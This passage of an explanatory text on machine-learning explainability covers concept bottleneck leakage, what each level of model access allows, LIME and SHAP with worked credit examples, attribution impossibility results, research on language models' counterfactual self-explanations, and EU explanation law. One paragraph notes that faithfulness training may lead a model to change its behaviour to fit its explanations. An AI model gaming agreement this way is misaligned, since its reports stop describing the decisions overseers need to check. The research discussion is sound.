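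Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, found more harm of this kind when the concept list was less complete. Espinosa Zarlenga had proposed two conditions for harmless leakage: the unlabelled part should contain whatever the concepts miss, and information about a concept should stay in that concept's own score. Verghese and colleagues prove that corrections can do unlimited harm even when the second condition holds exactly and the first comes arbitrarily close to holding. Training on fully corrected concepts reduced the harm from correcting every concept, but didn't reliably prevent harm when only some were corrected. They added a penalty for any single correction that increases the error, and using both made harmful corrections much rarer and smaller without reducing accuracy.

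When a user corrects a concept, a side channel may still carry its own uncorrected version. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and Laguna, 2026) describes a model that learns how the concepts and the side channel's unlabelled numbers vary together. When a user corrects a concept, the model also adjusts the unlabelled numbers that usually change with it.

### Why did the model see a white patch?

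With a strict bottleneck, people don't have to search for concepts after training, but the same difficulty arises in g, which is itself a neural network that classifies pictures as having a white patch or not. The explanation for why g output "patch" rather than "no patch" again depends on unlabeled activations.

Saralajew and colleagues checked where concept scores came from, using their model with patches 33 pixels wide, which let them trace each score to one place in the picture. When concepts were labelled per species, 80% of the scores for head concepts came from near the right part of the head, but only 18% of those for body concepts came from near the right part of the body. The model mostly scored body, wing and tail concepts from the head, which is a good guide to the species. When concepts were labelled per picture, the figure for body concepts rose to 46%, but was only 8% for tails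 and 4% for legs.

When the part of the bird that a concept describes was blurred, the concept's score in the concept embedding model fell by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. A user who compared the scores before and after would have seen almost no reason for the change in prediction.

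## What is lost when the internals are closed to the person explaining?

The person who has to explain a decision often doesn't have the model. A bank may rent its credit model from another company and still have to explain a decision to Mr Jones. If the bank has only black-box access, it can send the model applications and receive answers. White-box access would also let it read and change the model's weights and activations, and nearly all methods for recovering concepts and circuits require this access. There are several levels of access between the two.

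### What each kind of access adds

| Access to | Explanations that become possible | Errors that become easier to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Class labels | Counterfactuals found by trial and error | A suggested change that leaves the class as it was |
| Scores | Margins, LIME and SHAP | An influence too weak to change most decisions |
| Gradients | Fast counterfactual searches, integrated gradients | Invisible changes to many pixels that reverse a decision |
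| Activations and weights | Concept contributions, concept erasure, circuits | A named concept that the model doesn't use |
| Training data | Why the model learned to rely on a cue | Wrong labels and coincidences in the examples |

Class labels are enough to find Mr Jones's counterfactual. Suppose the bank wants the lowest whole-number income from 33 to 64 that would get him approved. If a higher income never hurts an applicant, the bank can find the answer, 35, in five queries by halving the range each time.

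However, small influences are hard to detect from labels alone. Suppose the model subtracts 0.2 from every woman's score. Changing "man" to "woman" on an application changes the decision only if the man scored at least 0 but less than 0.2. An inspector who sees only labels could therefore test many applications without noticing the penalty, while one who sees scores would notice it in the first pair.

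To answer a contrastive question, the inspector needs the scores of both the fact and the foil. If a bird classifier reports only that "magpie" has a probability of 0.6, the probability of "crow" could be 0.39 or 0.01. The margin in log-probability would be 0.4 in the first case and 4.1 in the second.

An outsider who can see the scores can also estimate how much each input value matters by changing the values one at a time. This takes one extra query per value, and a photograph can have 150,528 values. Someone with access to the gradients gets all the estimates from a single pass back through the network, which makes it practical to run searches like Wachter's on large inputs and to look for adversarial examples.

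Only someone with access to the internals can distinguish a bank that calculates adjusted income from one that looks up the same answers in a table. Someone who can read the activations can train a probe on them, but must also be able to change them to test whether the network uses what the probe detects.

Access to training data is separate from access to weights, because a person can have either without the other. The weights might show that a classifier uses fingers to recognise tench, but the training pictures of anglers holding the fish show why it learned to.

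A model's owner can also make black-box explanations misleading, since outsiders see only the answers that the owner lets them see.

### LIME and SHAP

Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, need only the model's scores. LIME generates altered copies of an input, records the model's score for each copy, and fits a linear formula to the results. The formula's weights are the explanation. Mr Jones's bank uses a linear formula, so LIME would find weights close to the true ones, 0.1 for income and −0.05 for debt. For a neural network, LIME's formula is an approximation that may be accurate only near the original input.

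SHAP divides a score among the features. It starts with the average score of a comparison group, usually the training data, then fills in the applicant's values one at a time and records how much each changes the expected score. These changes can depend on the order, so SHAP averages them over all possible orders to get each feature's contribution. The group's average plus all the contributions equals the applicant's score.

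Suppose the average applicant at Mr Jones's bank earns 40 and owes 30, which gives an average score of 4 − 1.5 − 3 = −0.5.

| Feature | Mr Jones | Average | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 32 | 40 | −0.8 |
| Debt | 10 | 30 | +1.0 |
| Total | | | +0.2 |

SHAP's contributions add up to the difference between Mr Jones's score of −0.3 and the average of −0.5. They therefore explain why he did slightly better than average, but he asked why the bank refused him rather than approving him. The foil is an average score, which here is itself a refusal. LIME's foil is also an average, because a line fitted in the usual way passes through the average of its samples. LIME's contributions therefore show how the input differs from a typical altered copy.

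A different comparison group gives a better foil. If the group consists of one approved applicant who earns 45, owes 20 and scores 0.5, the contributions are −1.3 for income and +0.5 for debt. They add up to −0.8, the full difference between the two applicants' scores, and explain why the bank approved her and refused him.

### What a contribution doesn't show

People often assume that raising a feature with a positive contribution would raise the score, and that a feature with a contribution of zero makes no difference. Liu and colleagues, for example, concluded that eligibility criteria for clinical trials had no effect on a measure of survival if their SHAP values were close to zero. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that such conclusions can be no more reliable than guesses. Their theorem has four conditions:

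- The method is complete, meaning that the contributions add up to the model's output minus the average output of the comparison group.
- The method is linear. If a model just adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the contribution it would get from its own function alone.
- The feature can vary over some range around its present value, and the comparison group includes values outside that range.
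- The model could be any of a rich family. Whatever the behaviour in question near the input, the family includes models that behave that way there and follow almost any simple pattern of straight pieces elsewhere.

SHAP and integrated gradients meet the first two conditions, and neural networks of moderate size usually meet the last.

Suppose someone who sees only the contributions has to decide whether a small rise in income would raise or lower the score. Let a be the chance of answering correctly when the rise would raise the score, and b the chance of answering correctly when it would lower the score, each for the least favourable model. By the theorem, a + b can't exceed 1. A coin toss achieves 0.5 + 0.5, so no way of reading the contributions can guarantee better accuracy than a coin toss. The same holds for any other pair of claims about the model's behaviour near the input.

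The proof holds the model's behaviour fixed near the input and changes it far away. For example, suppose three banks look only at income and all give Mr Jones a score of −0.3. The comparison group consists of people who earn 20 or 60.

| Bank | Effect of a small rise in his income | Average score of the group | Contribution of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Raises his score | −1.3 | +1 |
| B | Raises his score | 0.7 | −1 |
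| C | Lowers his score | −1.3 | +1 |

Banks A and B treat applicants with incomes close to his the same way, but the contributions of his income have opposite signs because the banks differ in how they score applicants with incomes far from his. His income has the same contribution at Banks A and C, although a raise would help him at one bank and hurt him at the other.

This result covers the worst case, and networks trained on real data might behave better. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They then tried to predict from the contributions what would happen if a feature changed by up to a tenth of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method was much better than guessing on images.

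The theorem still allows some predictions about how changes affect the output. If the model is linear, the contributions determine the effect of any change, so dividing a margin among concepts in a linear head is safe. Gradients correctly predict the effect of a small enough change. For larger changes, one can query the model many times. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries are enough to check whether ten pixels of a watermark affect an X-ray classifier. Provided that the output can't change too abruptly, the check detects output changes of more than 1% over 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can vary together, so this wouldn't work for a whole photograph.

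Information is lost mainly because a contribution combines the model's behaviour near the input and far from it into one number, from which the two can't be recovered. Closed internals are not the main cause, since integrated gradients fails even with access to gradients, while repeated queries succeed using only scores.

### Asking a language model about its own decision

A language model can classify a text and then explain its choice. The same weights produce both, so the explanation might make up for an outsider's lack of access to the internals. Researchers can test this by asking the model for a counterfactual, a version of the text edited to change its classification, and then having it classify that version in a fresh conversation.

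Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The models judged whether film reviews were positive and whether one text entailed another, then edited the text to try to get the opposite answer. On film reviews, the smallest Llama model's edits changed its own answer 4% of the time, compared with 89% for the largest. For the Qwen models, the figures were 12% and 87%. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

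Larger models also made more of their edits in passages that people had marked as evidence. Asking a model to list the important words before editing them usually increased this overlap. The explanations then looked more human, but they didn't describe the model's behaviour any better, because the edits weren't consistently more likely to change the answer.

An edit can change a classifier's answer and still explain little. In an example from Kalyvas and colleagues, the original review calls a film dull, predictable and unable to engage its audience, while the counterfactual calls it engaging, enjoyable and pleasantly surprising. Because the counterfactual reverses every judgment, a reader can't tell whether "dull" alone would have been enough for a negative verdict.

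Measuring how much larger such edits are than necessary requires knowing the smallest edit that works. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found the smallest edit by using tabular data with few possible inputs. In one task, a model predicted from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. With 80 ages and 24 levels of education, the researchers could get a prediction for all 1,920 combinations and find the nearest one with the opposite prediction. They did the same for house prices and heart disease, with four features each.

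Across seven models, the counterfactuals on the income task changed the model's answer 97% of the time. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the figure fell to 36%. The table shows the results for OpenAI's o3. Overshoot is how far the successful counterfactuals went beyond the change needed, as a share of the greatest possible distance between two cases.

| Task | Overshoot, any change | Overshoot, smallest change | Found the nearest case, any change | Found the nearest case, smallest change |
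|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 16% | 2% | 4% | 26% |
| House price | 42% | 1% | 0% | 24% |
| Heart disease | 50% | 2% | 0% | 18% |

When o3 could make any change, its counterfactuals always worked, but often because they were extreme. Asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, it gave the largest house in the data 46% of the time. When it had to make the smallest change that would work, it usually changed too little, and only about 40% of its counterfactuals worked.

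In a separate test, o3 always picked the nearest of four cases, so the difficulty wasn't arithmetic. Unstable answers didn't explain it either, because 91% of a Llama model's failed counterfactuals failed under all 50 rewordings of the income question. The researchers also read 30 samples of the reasoning that another model, DeepSeek-R1 70B, wrote before answering. It measured distances correctly but treated the classifier as a separate system whose decisions it couldn't check. Telling it to predict its own answers raised its success rate on house prices only from 21% to 23%.

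All seven models date from 2024 or 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its success, so it is hard to predict how current models would do. Kalyvas and colleagues found high success rates for large models, but their tests didn't look for the smallest edit that would work, so those results don't show how current models would do either.

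### Training models to describe their own computation

Ordinary training does little to teach a model what it would answer in another conversation. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models on this directly. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A", removed the hint, and recorded whether the answer changed and to what. Then they trained a copy of the model to predict the result. In a second task, the copy predicted what would happen if they replaced some of the original's activations with those from another sentence.

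| Model predicting the behaviour of Qwen3-8B | Removing a hint | Swapping activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain | 83% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to explain | 58% | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B, without this training | 9% | 5% |

The percentages are for completely correct predictions. The researchers chose the questions so that about half the answers would change, but without the training, Qwen3-8B predicted a change only 9% of the time.

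The gap between the first two rows gives a rough estimate of how much is lost when the weights are closed. An outsider who can only query a model can still record the effects of hints on it and train a different model to predict them, but can't train a copy. The copy's advantage seems to come from having similar internals. An older Llama model of the same size described features inside Llama-3.1-8B as well as a copy did. A Llama model with nearly nine times as many parameters did no better on those features, and did clearly worse at describing whole sets of activations.

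The method uses a trained copy to explain a frozen model, so it isn't quite self-explanation. The advantage is that training the copy can't change the decisions it is supposed to explain.

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) trained a model to explain its answers faithfully. In their example, a model asked why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report might answer "to be helpful", but switch to "to take credit" if somebody inserts "secretly" into the question. A faithful explanation should mention the inserted word if it changed the answer and leave it out if it didn't. The researchers rewarded the model during training whenever its explanation followed this rule.

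The researchers measured the correlation between whether a word had changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. A model that mentioned every word would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. For words inserted at random, the training raised the score from near zero to 0.54 for Llama3.1-8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. The researchers also trained models only to answer yes or no when asked whether a word had made a difference. These models learned to do this about as well, but their explanations still failed to mention the words that mattered. Detecting an influence and reporting it appear to be separate skills, at least in models of this size.

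The training also transferred poorly to other kinds of inserted text. After training on random words, the Llama model scored only 0.18 when the inserted text was a hint, such as a teacher's opinion, and the Qwen model showed no comparable transfer.

Some of the improvement may not come from better explanations. Cheah and colleagues decided which words were influential by testing each model before training, and didn't test again as the model changed. The model could therefore have improved its score partly by changing its decisions to fit the old labels. Any training that rewards agreement between explanations and behaviour carries this risk. *Self-CTRL* (2026) defines a self-explanation as faithful when what a model writes about its behaviour in one context predicts what it does in another. A model can reach this agreement by changing either its explanations or its behaviour. If it changes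 its behaviour, the explanation is true of the new model but not of the decisions the old one made.

### What the law requires

In 2017 Wachter and colleagues wrote that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, contained no legally binding right to an explanation. In 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, found that it does, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22).

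The case began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which assesses people's credit automatically, had rated her as a poor risk. When she asked how it had reached this rating, it gave her a score that suggested very good credit and said it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. It argued that trade secrecy protected the rest.

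The court held that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible so that she can contest the decision. A complicated formula or a description of every step in the calculation isn't enough, so handing over a network's weights wouldn't be either, even though they determine every decision the network makes.

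In its press release about the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union says it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. This supports counterfactuals, but one would probably not be enough, because the person must also be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. Mr Jones's counterfactual mentions his income but doesn't show that his debt counted at all. A list of the data used, with the effect of changing each item, would come much closer to meeting this requirement.

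A company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret has to give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. Austrian law had excluded access to trade secrets as a general rule, which national law can't do. This way, the authority or court may see more of the model than the applicant does. This matters because the applicant couldn't have discovered from the explanation alone that it was wrong. In the Austrian case, she had reason to suspect it only because her supposedly good score didn't fit the refusal.

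Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, as Mahale quotes the amended text, instead entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in reaching the decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies to decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people's credit.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act in July 2026 and made it less clear when this right begins. The original start date for most of the act was 2 August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, the new date for high-risk systems of this kind is 2 December 2027. Applicants should clearly be able to rely on Article 86 from then. They might be able to argue that it already applies, because it isn't among the act's rules for high-risk systems. Another law firm's summary, Steptoe's *EU AI Act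 Amendments Enter into Force*, notes that obligations the amendments don't specifically address keep their old dates.

A counterfactual alone would not satisfy Article 86, because it doesn't describe the system's role. "You would have been approved with an income of 35" doesn't reveal whether the model made the decision itself or advised a loan officer who could have overruled it. A counterfactual may also leave out a main element of the decision, as it does with Mr Jones's debt.

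The organisation that uses the system must explain its decisions, and that organisation may be a bank that only rents its model. The bank can describe its own procedure and find counterfactuals with a few queries. To identify the main elements of a decision, it needs either many more queries or help from the company that built the model. The AI Act requires that company to document the system's "general logic", but a circuit would be a poor basis for this documentation, since analysts who use different settings can find different circuits for the same behaviour.
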